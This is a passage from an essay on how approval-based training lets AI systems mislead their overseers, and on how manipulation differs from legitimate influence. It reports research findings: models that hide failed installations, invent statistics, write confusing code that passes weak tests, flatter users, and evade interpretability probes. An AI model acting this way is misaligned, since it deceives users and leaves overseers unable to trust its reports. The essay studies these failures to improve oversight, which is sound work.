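up to a constant. Here o(s) is what the evaluator sees of run s, B(s′ | o(s)) is the probability the evaluator then gives to run s′ having happened, and G(s′) is the true return of s′. The sum covers every possible run. Training therefore rewards the AI for how good its work looks, averaged over what the evaluator thinks may have happened.

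An evaluator can err in either direction. The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or again zero. Write J for a policy's average true return, J_obs for its average return as the evaluator sees it, and E⁺ and E⁻ for its average over- and underestimation errors. Lang and colleagues use these to define two failures, each relative to some reference policy:

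- **Deceptive inflation** raises both E⁺ and J_obs. The AI looks better because the evaluator overestimates it more.
- **Overjustification** lowers E⁻ but also lowers J. The AI corrects an unfairly low opinion of its work at too high a price.

They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning, but spends the whole hour proving how much got done. The adviser ends up better informed about the past week, but the project suffers.

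Their main theorem assumes that each state of the world always produces the same observation. Take a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J, and compare it with one that is best by J but not by J_obs. The policy that RLHF prefers must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the definitions, because

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

for every policy. The policy that RLHF prefers has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one. The difference between E⁺ and E⁻ must therefore be larger, so either E⁺ has risen or E⁻ has fallen.

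### A failed installation, with numbers

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software. Installing a graphics driver earns 1 point. The assistant can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips, which earns 10 more points if it works and loses 5 if it fails. It can run the installation normally, so that a failure leaves an error in the log, or suppress the error messages. A hidden failure loses one extra point because the user dislikes hidden failures.

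Suppose the installation works half the time. When only the driver appears in the log, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped there and that it hid a failure.

| What happened | True return | Return as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| Installation failed, error shown | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 |
| Assistant stopped after the driver | 1 | −2 |

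Both −2s come from the same ambiguous log, which the evaluator values at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. An assistant that logs normally has an average return of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and the evaluator estimates it correctly. An assistant that suppresses errors has a true average of 3.0 but appears to average 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. RLHF therefore selects the assistant that hides its failures, which is deceptive inflation. Normal logging would look better only if the evaluator thought a hidden failure was more than five times as likely as an early stop.

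But a more suspicious evaluator can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a log showing only the driver hides a failure. The assistant should stop, since stopping is worth 1 and trying openly is worth −2.5 on average. But to the evaluator, stopping appears to be worth 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4 and hiding errors −2.86, so trying openly looks best. The assistant attempts an installation that will probably fail, because this is the only way to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

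Both errors arise because the evaluator doesn't know which policy produced the log. An evaluator who knew the policy and reasoned perfectly would judge it correctly on average, even without seeing the log. Real evaluators have to estimate from experience how often an AI hides things, and training can change that rate while they still rely on their old estimate.

### Correcting for what people cannot see

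Developers might try to correct for evaluators' blind spots by modeling what each evaluator saw and believed. Sometimes this is enough to recover the true returns up to a constant, and Lang and colleagues show that small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs then cause only small errors in the result. In other cases, the ratings don't contain the necessary information. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the comparisons determine only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by the evaluator's beliefs. A learner could fit every comparison while giving an enormous value to success with errors suppressed and a very low one to success without, which would train the assistant to hide its errors.

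Lang and colleagues tried the correction on four simulated cases in which ordinary RLHF had gone wrong. It produced the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth, the installation example with even odds, where the assistant kept hiding errors.

The theorem identifies possible failures but doesn't show how common or severe they are. It also generously assumes that evaluators calculate expected values, which real people rarely do, and that what they see depends only on what happened, not on how the AI describes it. A chatbot usually reports on its own work, which gives it more room to mislead than the installation assistant had.

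### When the overseer knows more than the AI

An AI can also make a bad decision because its overseer knows more than it does. In Christiano's bridge example, Arthur faces a 1% risk that a bridge will collapse. Hugh knows whether it will hold, but Arthur has to choose without that knowledge. Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, so dying on the bridge scores the same as taking an unnecessary detour, and Arthur accepts the risk.

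The table compares this scale with the two repairs from *Approval directed agents*: grading outcomes by how good or bad they are, and rating the decision by what Arthur knew. The numbers for the repairs are invented, with a fatal crash counted as 10,000 times as bad as a detour's delay.

| How Hugh rates | Cross, bridge holds | Cross, bridge collapses | Detour | Expected rating for crossing | Expected rating for detour |
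|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the best action, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 if the bridge would have collapsed, otherwise 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| By how good the outcome is | 1 | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| By what Arthur knew | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Either repair makes Arthur take the detour. Grading by outcome also lets him work out how much risk to accept. With these numbers, he would cross only if the chance of a collapse were below 1 in 10,000. But a scale with room for a catastrophe at the bottom puts ordinary choices close together near the top. If Arthur's predictions of Hugh's ratings are off by even a thousandth, the error could be larger than the difference between the ratings for a detour and a safe crossing.

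Rating by what Arthur knew avoids this problem, but Hugh then has to find out what Arthur knew, which is the problem of informed oversight again. Christiano suggests using both repairs. He also suggests that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him even if Arthur correctly predicts the answer. Arthur will then also ask when he only thinks he knows what Hugh wants.

### Raters who could not catch the errors

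*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training on approval affects people's ability to spot mistakes. The researchers used two small language models, now several generations old. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language, and paid them more for correct judgements. The readers had three minutes for each answer. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases.

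The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of similar answers and once with one built from general chatbot ratings. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests available. This stood in for human approval, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. In the table, the error rate is how often people misjudged an output. The false positive rate is how often they accepted a wrong output as right, on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

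| Training | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more accurate, but people approved of them more. In the first row, the readers ended up wrong more than half the time. They used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training, so they hadn't become careless. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

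The evaluators' comments and the models' outputs suggested how the models had done it. The question-answering model invented statistics and picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments also contradicted themselves less often than before. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. A program from the untrained model had passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

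When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This makes the flawed reward a much more likely cause than anything else about the training. The time limits probably contributed too. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, too long for almost anyone to read in three minutes, so the readers judged from part of the evidence, as Lang and colleagues' evaluators do. The experiment doesn't show how experts with a whole day would have done.

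Looking inside the models didn't help either. Wen and colleagues adapted a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier version had detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but the adapted probe did little better than chance on the model that had learned to mislead people through RLHF. A developer who wants to read an AI's knowledge directly, as jessicat suggested, therefore can't assume that a method that detects deliberately planted deception will also detect deception that training produces by accident.

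### Telling the judge how things turned out

Many facts that a rater lacks become obvious later. A customer who can't inspect a television before buying it will soon find out whether it has the right screen. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a training method that gives evaluators this kind of information before they rate a chatbot. After the chatbot gives its advice, the user makes a decision, another model simulates the result, and the evaluator rates the advice knowing that result.

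In ordinary RLHF, the evaluator has to predict how the advice will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction:

foresight value = E[U | what the user believes after the conversation]

hindsight value = E[U | what the simulator believes without the conversation]

where U is the benefit that the user eventually gets. The conversation still affects what the user decides to buy, so bad advice leads to a bad purchase and a low rating. But the chatbot can't make the simulated product any better by praising it. The simulator may be wrong about the product, but its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to cause them.

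In the main experiments, the chatbot advised on shopping. The user had a requirement, such as an 8K screen, and only the chatbot could see which products met it. A larger language model played both the evaluator and the simulator. Chatbots trained on immediate ratings became more popular and less useful during training. One said that two of the three televisions on offer had 8K screens, while a chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

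Liang and colleagues then tested trained chatbots on 200 people across ten shopping scenarios. True utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 would score 0.8. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, once right after deciding and once after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

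| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On average, the people who used the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing, but their immediate ratings did not reflect this. A company that compared the two chatbots by immediate satisfaction would have found them practically equal. The second chatbot also did better on standard tests of truthfulness and sycophancy, although its extra training had covered only shopping.

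These are large effects on real people, but shopping for a television suits the method. Whether the purchase was a mistake depends on one fact, which the buyer soon learns. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need a more elaborate simulation. If an AI advises on a career or a merger, the simulator may predict the outcome little better than the evaluator can. The method also assumes that the user's preferences are fixed, and researchers dispute whether hindsight feedback is safe when an AI can also change those preferences.

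### Lending the judge another AI

A human overseer could also use AI systems to check an AI's work. This is one form of scalable oversight, the attempt to keep human judgement useful as AI systems become more capable. An AI assistant can write test cases for a program, criticise an answer, or break a large task into pieces that a person can check. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge, and each gains by exposing what the other has left out.

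Assistance should help most when the missing fact is easy to recognise once someone points it out. An opponent in a debate could have refuted the model's wrong answer by quoting a sentence from the passage, or given the programmers an input that broke the program. The hidden message in the cat picture is harder, because the assistant has nothing to show the judge unless it knows how the other AI encoded the message.

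Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that researchers had tested few of these techniques on subtle, misleading errors. An assistant that finds ordinary bugs may miss those that survive training against human approval, since such training removes the mistakes people usually notice. The task-specific reward model in their own study learned from ratings by people with no time limit, which Khan and colleagues had collected for research on debate. Training against it still raised the false positive rate by 24 points among readers with a time limit. This wasn't a test of debate, because those readers had no opposing debater to help them, but it shows that more careful ratings at the start don't guarantee honest answers at the end. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues used another model to screen out harmful conversations, their booking chatbot moved to a subtler kind of harm.

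*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers a harder version of the task, in which AI agents do alignment research and people have to judge the results. The agents' work may rest on arguments that people can't evaluate. AI systems that share weights, training data or training methods may also make more similar mistakes than human researchers would, which matters when an overseer uses one AI to check another. Suppose each of two assistants misses 10% of serious errors. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of the errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 10% get past both, and the second assistant makes the overseer more confident without catching anything new. The paper regards scalable oversight and generalisation as the two leading ways to train agents for work that is hard to supervise. Generalisation relies on what agents learn from tasks people can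 check carrying over to tasks they can't. The paper argues that both approaches face new difficulties when the work is alignment research.

Lang and colleagues suggest instead letting overseers ask the AI being judged about whatever features of the situation matter to the rating. But the answers are useful only if the AI reports what it really believes, in terms that people understand, and nobody knew how to ensure this when the paper was written. They also suggest combining many cheap ratings from people with partial views with a few expensive ones from people who have seen everything. This works only if somebody can see and understand everything in at least some cases.

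### Why nobody can show all the relevant facts

Even an honest and capable assistant can't tell an overseer everything. If 200 facts bear on a decision and the overseer has time to read 20, there are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose the 20, even ignoring order and wording. An AI that chooses them and is scored on the overseer's rating has an incentive to find the most flattering selection, and every fact in that selection can be true. Wen and colleagues' question-answering model did something like this when it supported wrong answers with real quotations, which checking against the text would only have confirmed as real.

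A rule that the AI must report every relevant fact doesn't specify which facts are relevant. A fact could count as relevant if learning it would change the overseer's rating, but whether it would depends on what the overseer has already heard. News that a supplier has raised its prices means little to the bookkeeper's client until she learns that her firm has just signed a five-year contract with that supplier. The order of the facts can also change her first impression, which affects how she interprets everything that follows. Philosophers who define what is good for a person as what that person would want with full information also have to say how the person would receive that information.

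An overseer's rating may also depend on how the information is worded. For example, an overseer may rate an assistant differently when told that it finds 95% of errors than when told that it misses one in twenty, although the two descriptions are equivalent. Giving both takes more of the overseer's limited time, and their order may still affect the rating.

Developers can let someone other than the AI choose the facts the overseer sees. They could write a checklist that always includes costs, known errors and irreversible effects, but it would omit anything they hadn't foreseen. The overseer could ask for facts instead, but an overseer who doesn't suspect a mistake won't ask about it. A second AI could choose, but its developers would need a standard for a fair selection, and it could also influence the overseer. No one could steer a random sample, but if the overseer has time for only 20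 of 200 facts, the sample would miss any given fact nine times in ten, including one that should have changed the overseer's mind.

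## Telling manipulation from legitimate influence

An AI that teaches, warns or advises people well will change what they approve of, and is meant to. For example, someone who learns that a supplier has raised its prices will rate the next order differently. "Uninfluenced" approval therefore has to mean approval free of manipulation, rather than approval that the AI has left unchanged, and this requires some way of telling manipulation from teaching.

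In two invented cases, a user's rating of an AI assistant rises from 4 out of 10 to 9 over a school term. Ana thinks she is bad at maths. Her AI tutor picks exercises slightly harder than those she can already do and praises her when she improves, but never mentions how it picks them. By the end of term she enjoys maths. Ben writes weak poems, and his chatbot praises every one he shows it. By the end of term he believes he is gifted. Most people would be glad for Ana and uneasy about Ben.

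### What makes influence manipulative

Manipulation usually means influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, but plenty of harmless influence also fits that definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in 2026) groups most accounts of how manipulation differs from harmless influence under three ideas: it bypasses reason, tricks people, or pressures them.

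Taken literally, influence bypasses reason when it works without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. That would exclude the chatbot's flattery of Ben, who hears the praise, reflects that the chatbot has read more poetry than anyone he knows, and concludes that he has talent. A looser version counts any non-rational influence on a decision, which covers flattery but also Ana's pleasure in being praised, and even dressing up for a job interview. One could reply that some emotional appeals are rational, but then one has to say which, and that is nearly the same question as which influences are manipulative.

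A more promising version is based on whether the influence responds to reasons. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if the person being influenced is reasoning throughout. Ana's tutor praises her because she has improved and would not do so otherwise, whereas Ben's chatbot would praise his poems however bad they were. Developers could test for this by ruining the best lines of a poem and seeing whether the chatbot's praise changes. But there are many kinds of reason. Ben has good reason to doubt his talent, yet he may also have a reason to welcome the praise if it keeps him happily writing.

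Noggle's own 1996 account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery that can involve more than false beliefs. On this account, beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and a manipulator tries to make another person's attitudes fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and a pattern of attention if it dwells on something that hardly matters. As expected, Ben counts as manipulated, since he ends up with a false belief and misplaced pride, and Ana doesn't, since her new confidence is accurate.

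But philosophers disagree about which standard determines what is faulty. Noggle proposed in 1996 that it is the influencer's own. On that view, a chatbot that sincerely overrated Ben's poems would not be manipulating him, though it is unclear whether a chatbot has such standards at all. The models that Williams and colleagues trained to give harmful advice almost always justified it in their private reasoning as good for the user. If the standard is objective, someone has to say which desires and feelings are correct. This is much harder to do for a wish to spend one's life writing poems that nobody reads than for a belief about a sum.

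Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation without judging the resulting attitudes. In *Online Manipulation* (2018), they define it as hidden influence that subverts another person's power to decide. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) adds that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in how people decide. This addition matters for Ana, because her tutor's method is hidden from her but doesn't exploit a weakness. If hiddenness were enough, she would count as manipulated. Ben is a harder case for this account, because he may know that his chatbot flatters everyone and still find that a month of praise has changed his opinion of himself.

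Nagging and guilt trips are also easy to notice, yet people call them manipulative. Accounts based on pressure cover these cases. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor lets a patient see that refusing a drug will upset the doctor, and the patient agrees in order to protect the relationship. The doctor hasn't lied, and the patient could still refuse. Ben's chatbot applies no such pressure unless, for example, it turns cold when he mentions showing his poems to someone else. Most defenders of these accounts claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation, so Ben's case is not a counterexample.

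| Manipulation is influence that… | Ana's tutor | Ben's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| works without deliberation | No | No |
| works by non-rational means | Partly | Yes |
| deliberately fails to track reasons | No | Yes, if a chatbot can act deliberately |
| produces faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | No | Yes |
| is hidden and exploits a weakness | No | Only if he doesn't notice |
| applies pressure short of coercion | No | No |

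Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure leaves open what the two have in common. In 2025 Noggle proposed that both work by inducing mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty attitude, while pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen replied in the same year that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will ever define manipulation. He argued that influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features of manipulation it has, with no sharp boundary. If Cohen is right, the designers of an AI objective that needs a yes-or-no answer will have to choose a cutoff that the concept doesn't provide.

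An AI also can't avoid non-rational influence, since equivalent wordings of the same fact can earn different ratings. It has to choose some wording, but that doesn't justify choosing whichever one earns the highest rating. Some philosophers infer that because such influence is unavoidable, choosing the wording deliberately is harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers on a crowded underground train can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival out of the door.

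### How a want was formed

Theories of autonomy ask what makes a desire a person's own. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman argued that it depends on the desire's history. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had they attended. The person must also be minimally rational, not deceiving themselves, and free from influences that inhibit self-reflection.

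On this test, Ana would probably find nothing to object to if she looked back at how the tutor chose her exercises. Ben might well object on learning that the chatbot praised everyone's poems. The test doesn't require anyone to decide whether maths is a better hobby than poetry. Its weak point is that the influence has already shaped the person looking back. A month of flattery could leave Ben so attached to his chatbot that he doesn't mind. Christman's condition about inhibited reflection is meant to exclude such cases, but applying it requires a way to tell whether flattery has inhibited Ben's reflection or merely informed it.

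Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about how people's wants adjust to what they can get. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive when the adjustment happens through a causal process that the person doesn't control or notice. He contrasts this with deliberate character planning, where people knowingly work on their own desires, as a runner might by taking up swimming after an injury ends their running.

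An AI scored on approval could raise its score by encouraging adaptive preferences, where people want only what they think they can have. If an AI tutor can't get Ana to university, it may earn a better rating by making university seem pointless to her than by admitting failure. But adaptive preferences also form without a manipulator. Ana might have given up on university before she met the tutor, because nobody she knew had gone. Her approval would then still reflect what she thought she could have, even though the AI hadn't manipulated her. Removing an AI's influence therefore protects the wants people already have, including those they formed under deprivation.

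### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Definitions of manipulation by people tend to depend on what the manipulator knows or intends, which is hard to establish for software. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four axes on which definitions differ and considers what researchers could measure on each, but does not propose its own definition.

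| Axis | Question | Possible measurement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does changing the person raise the AI's reward in training? | Draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the AI's action through the person to the reward | It is often unclear what the diagram should contain |
| Intent | Does the AI influence the person as part of a plan? | Alter how its actions affect the person and see whether it adapts to keep its influence | Researchers don't agree on what counts as planning |
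| Covertness | How unaware is the person of what the AI is trying to change? | Ask people, or test how well they can predict the AI | People may be mistaken, or say yes because someone asked |
| Harm | Did the influence leave the person worse off? | Compare the person with how they would otherwise have been | Someone has to choose the comparison and say which changes are bad |

An incentive to manipulate is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A language model can pick up manipulative habits from novels and internet arguments without being rewarded for them, and a system with an incentive may lack the data or ability to act on it. Still, Carroll, Chan and colleagues expect incentives to cause much of the manipulation that AI systems learn in practice, so removing them is worthwhile however manipulation is defined.

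Requiring intent would separate systematic manipulation from accidents. A system that tries random actions during training may do something manipulative once and never repeat it. Hal Ashton adapted a definition from criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Ben's chatbot could have criticised his poems, and it benefits from his ratings. But researchers would have to examine its internal model of Ben to find out whether it foresees that praise will change his opinion of himself, and they can't yet do that reliably.

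Some philosophers would drop the foresight requirement. Suppose a company's software tests many versions of a web page and keeps those that hold people's attention longest. It may settle on versions that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influencing someone without regard to whether the method reveals reasons to them. His definition fits this software well. It also fits training on approval, since a thumbs-up rewards an answer equally whether or not the user had a good reason to like it. Others would blame the designers for taking too little care.

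Carroll, Chan and colleagues think influence probably has to be covert to count as manipulation. They argue that influence people know about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. This seems to leave out some cases. A teenager who nags for a new phone does it openly, and the parent doesn't agree to the nagging but can still say no. Ben might also be aware of the flattery without having agreed to its effect on him.

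The most contested questions are about harm. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, largely because people rarely change a default. Whether this harms anyone depends on whether one counts the lives it saves or the decisions people no longer make for themselves. A good result also doesn't settle whether influence was manipulative. If Ana's tutor had falsely told her that she was top of the class, she might have learned just as much maths, but many people would still object.

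Some researchers have proposed counting all intentional influence as manipulation, to avoid having to judge harm. But Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that a program that orders maths exercises to improve learning is meant to change what its students believe, and would be useless otherwise. Ana's tutor and Ben's chatbot both have an incentive to change their users, and either could be acting on a plan. The tutor may even be more covert. Only the harm axis reliably separates them, and it is the one on which people's values differ most.

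Recent tests of language models combine the axes in different ways. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, requires influence to be strategic and covert. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) looks for deliberate attempts to bypass a person's capacity to reason. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) considers whether influence is hidden, exploits vulnerabilities or is tailored to the individual, but doesn't require all three. If a chatbot openly told Ben that it praised everyone, its praise could count as manipulative under *The Hidden Puppet Master*, because it plays on his vanity, but not under *CogManip*, because it isn't covert. A low score on one test is therefore weak evidence of a low score on another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

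### The same model with two stories

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that nudges someone to stand up. The nudge may serve the person's interests if the agent gives it because their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative if its main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's rules on customers' behaviour. The agent's action and the person's response could be identical in both cases.

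The problem also affects formal models. In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues give a second example alongside Bob and the conspiracy theories. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. She rates a nudge −100 when tired but +100 when energised, and when energised she wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired and would object.

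Replacing "nudge" with "show conspiracy theories" and "energised" with "influenced" turns Diana's case into Bob's. The states, actions, transition probabilities and ratings stay the same. Suppose developers have a general rule that takes such a model and returns the best behaviour for the AI. The rule receives the same input for Diana as for Bob, so it must return the same behaviour. Anyone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but the other AI should leave Bob alone must be relying on something outside the model. Carroll and colleagues call this an identification problem. Even if each case has a correct answer, developers can't identify it from the mathematics alone.

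They don't insist that nudging Diana is right, since she may reasonably want to be left in peace. One pair of cases with the same structure and different answers is enough for the argument. Ana and Ben are another such pair if the model records only a rating that rises from 4 to 9.

The model leaves out facts that would separate the cases, such as that conspiracy theories are mostly false or that Diana signed up for a personal trainer. For a single product, a designer might manage to add such facts by hand. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this works for something like social media, where any post may affect a user's hobbies, travel plans or politics. A designer also has to know which facts to add. Recording whether a claim is true helps only if someone has already decided that changing people's minds with falsehoods is worse than changing them with truths.

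### Why approval cannot define legitimacy by itself

A natural suggestion is to let people decide which facts matter. Influence would be legitimate if the person affected would approve of it as legitimate. But people's approval of influence is itself open to influence. If Ben judges after a month of flattery, he may approve of the flattery because it worked. To prevent this, the definition has to say which of his judgements count:

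an influence is legitimate if and only if the person would approve of it, judging from a state that only legitimate influence has produced

The word "legitimate" now appears on both sides of the definition, so the definition can have several solutions. Suppose Ben starts with no view about how people should respond to poems. A month of flattery would make him approve of flattery and resent criticism as cruel, while a month of honest criticism would make him value criticism and despise flattery.

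| Suppose the only legitimate influence is… | Ben judges after a month of… | He then approves of… | Does this satisfy the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| flattery | flattery | flattery only | Yes |
| criticism | criticism | criticism only | Yes |

Both answers are consistent, so the definition gives no reason to prefer either. It would help to use the view Ben held before he met either influence, if he had one, but his upbringing and friends will have shaped that view too. Asking other people makes the result depend less on any one person's influences, but it doesn't remove the problem, particularly if they use the same chatbot.

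The same circularity arises in training. If people label examples of influence as legitimate or manipulative, an AI may learn only "what these people would call legitimate", as with Demski's labelled scenes of bridge-building. The AI would then benefit from making its influence look legitimate.

### Ways out of the circle

One reply is to define manipulation without mentioning approval or wrongness. Allen Wood argues that words like "manipulation" are more useful in moral argument if they refer to objective facts about a situation, which can then serve as reasons for condemning it. An outsider can check whether a chatbot told Ben something false, hid who was paying for its advice, or turned cold when he disagreed, all without asking whether Ben approves. Anne Barnhill similarly suggests that, in much applied work, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that prompted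 the complaint and asking whether it is a problem. A list of such features avoids the circularity for the features it includes. But choosing them still takes judgement, and an AI under pressure to win approval will tend to find forms of influence that the list leaves out, such as sincere-sounding praise that contains no false statement.

A more modest reply is that people manage without a theory. Carroll and colleagues note that people usually help each other acceptably even though nobody has settled how to help someone whose preferences change. A good teacher, for example, doesn't need a definition of manipulation. This is encouraging, but people's success depends partly on limits that may not apply to AI. A teacher has a few hours a week and can try only so many approaches, and the pupils can tell each other how they were treated. A chatbot can learn from millions of conversations which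 approach works on which kind of person.

In a series of posts called *The Value Change Problem* (2023), the researcher Nora Ammann argues that people's values are malleable and that some changes to them are legitimate while others are not. She thinks legitimacy depends on the process of change, particularly on how far people can determine for themselves how their values develop. She describes two opposite risks. An AI may cause illegitimate change, for example when a system trained to predict people makes them more predictable. It may also prevent legitimate change by holding people to a simplified version of what they valued before. An AI that kept Ana hating maths out of respect for her original preferences would be preventing legitimate change.

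Under Ammann's criterion, people can endorse a surprising result and still reject how it came about. The criterion reduces the circularity because we can partly observe a person's ability to steer a change, such as whether Ana could have questioned the tutor, stopped the lessons or gone elsewhere. But most value change involves other people, often ones with more knowledge or power, and someone still has to decide how much of their influence is compatible with determining one's own values.

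Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn similar ideas into constraints on an AI. They argue that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, so an AI can't avoid shaping them and developers should govern how it does so. The AI still tries to improve people's well-being, as best it can estimate it, but only by policies that meet five conditions:

- **Inner coherence:** the AI does not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
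- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back from the end of the period, the person does not strongly wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences do not move too far from where they would have gone under a baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences do not grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the AI is about what someone wants, the more it keeps their options open.

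Bounded influence is the most precise of these. Write θₜ for the person's preferences at time t, π for the AI's policy and π₀ for the baseline. The divergence Δₜ is the distance between the preferences expected under π and those expected under π₀. The AI has to satisfy

Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B and Δₜ ≤ δ at every step

where B is a total budget and δ is a limit for any one time. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline. Suppose that a human tutor would raise Ana's interest in maths from 4 to 5, 6 and then 7 over three terms, while the AI raises it from 4 to 5, 7 and then 9. The divergences are 0, 0, 1 and 2, which add up to 3. With B = 4 and δ = 1.5, the AI stays within its budget but breaks the limit in the last term.

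Kanwal and Tran present δ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits how far apart the two paths are at any moment, so it would allow a sudden jump of 1.5 but not a slow drift to 2. The budget also penalises lasting changes more than passing ones, since a permanent difference uses up some of it at every step. It seems right to penalise an addiction more because it lasts, but wrong to treat an education the same way.

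Whether influence counts as manipulation depends largely on the baseline. Ben's chatbot has moved him a long way compared with a candid editor, but hardly at all compared with a circle of admiring friends. Reflective endorsement doesn't help, because it uses his preferences at the end, and by then he likes the flattery. The chatbot might fail the epistemic integrity condition, since Ben's belief in his talent has become less accurate, but Kanwal and Tran apply that condition only to factual errors, and people dispute whether the quality of a poem is a fact. They acknowledge that their conditions are not uniquely correct and that a baseline of no intervention fails where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. The proposal is a mathematical sketch that hasn't been tested in experiments yet, and it leaves the distance measure and all the limits open. Its advantage is that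 designers have to state these choices openly, so others can challenge them.

### The written rules of Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies need a working standard for manipulation even though philosophers disagree about what it is. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 version) describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave. Anthropic uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority on its vision for Claude. It allows Claude to change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. It also offers a rough check, which is that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable telling them about.

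These rules draw on both the trickery and the hidden-influence accounts, and they handle the cases of Ana and Ben well. Ana's tutor could explain how it picks exercises without making them less useful. If the chatbot told Ben that it praised every poem, most of the praise would lose its effect. But the check depends on the model's judgement of what it would be comfortable disclosing, and a model that has learned to treat flattery as kindness may be comfortable disclosing it.

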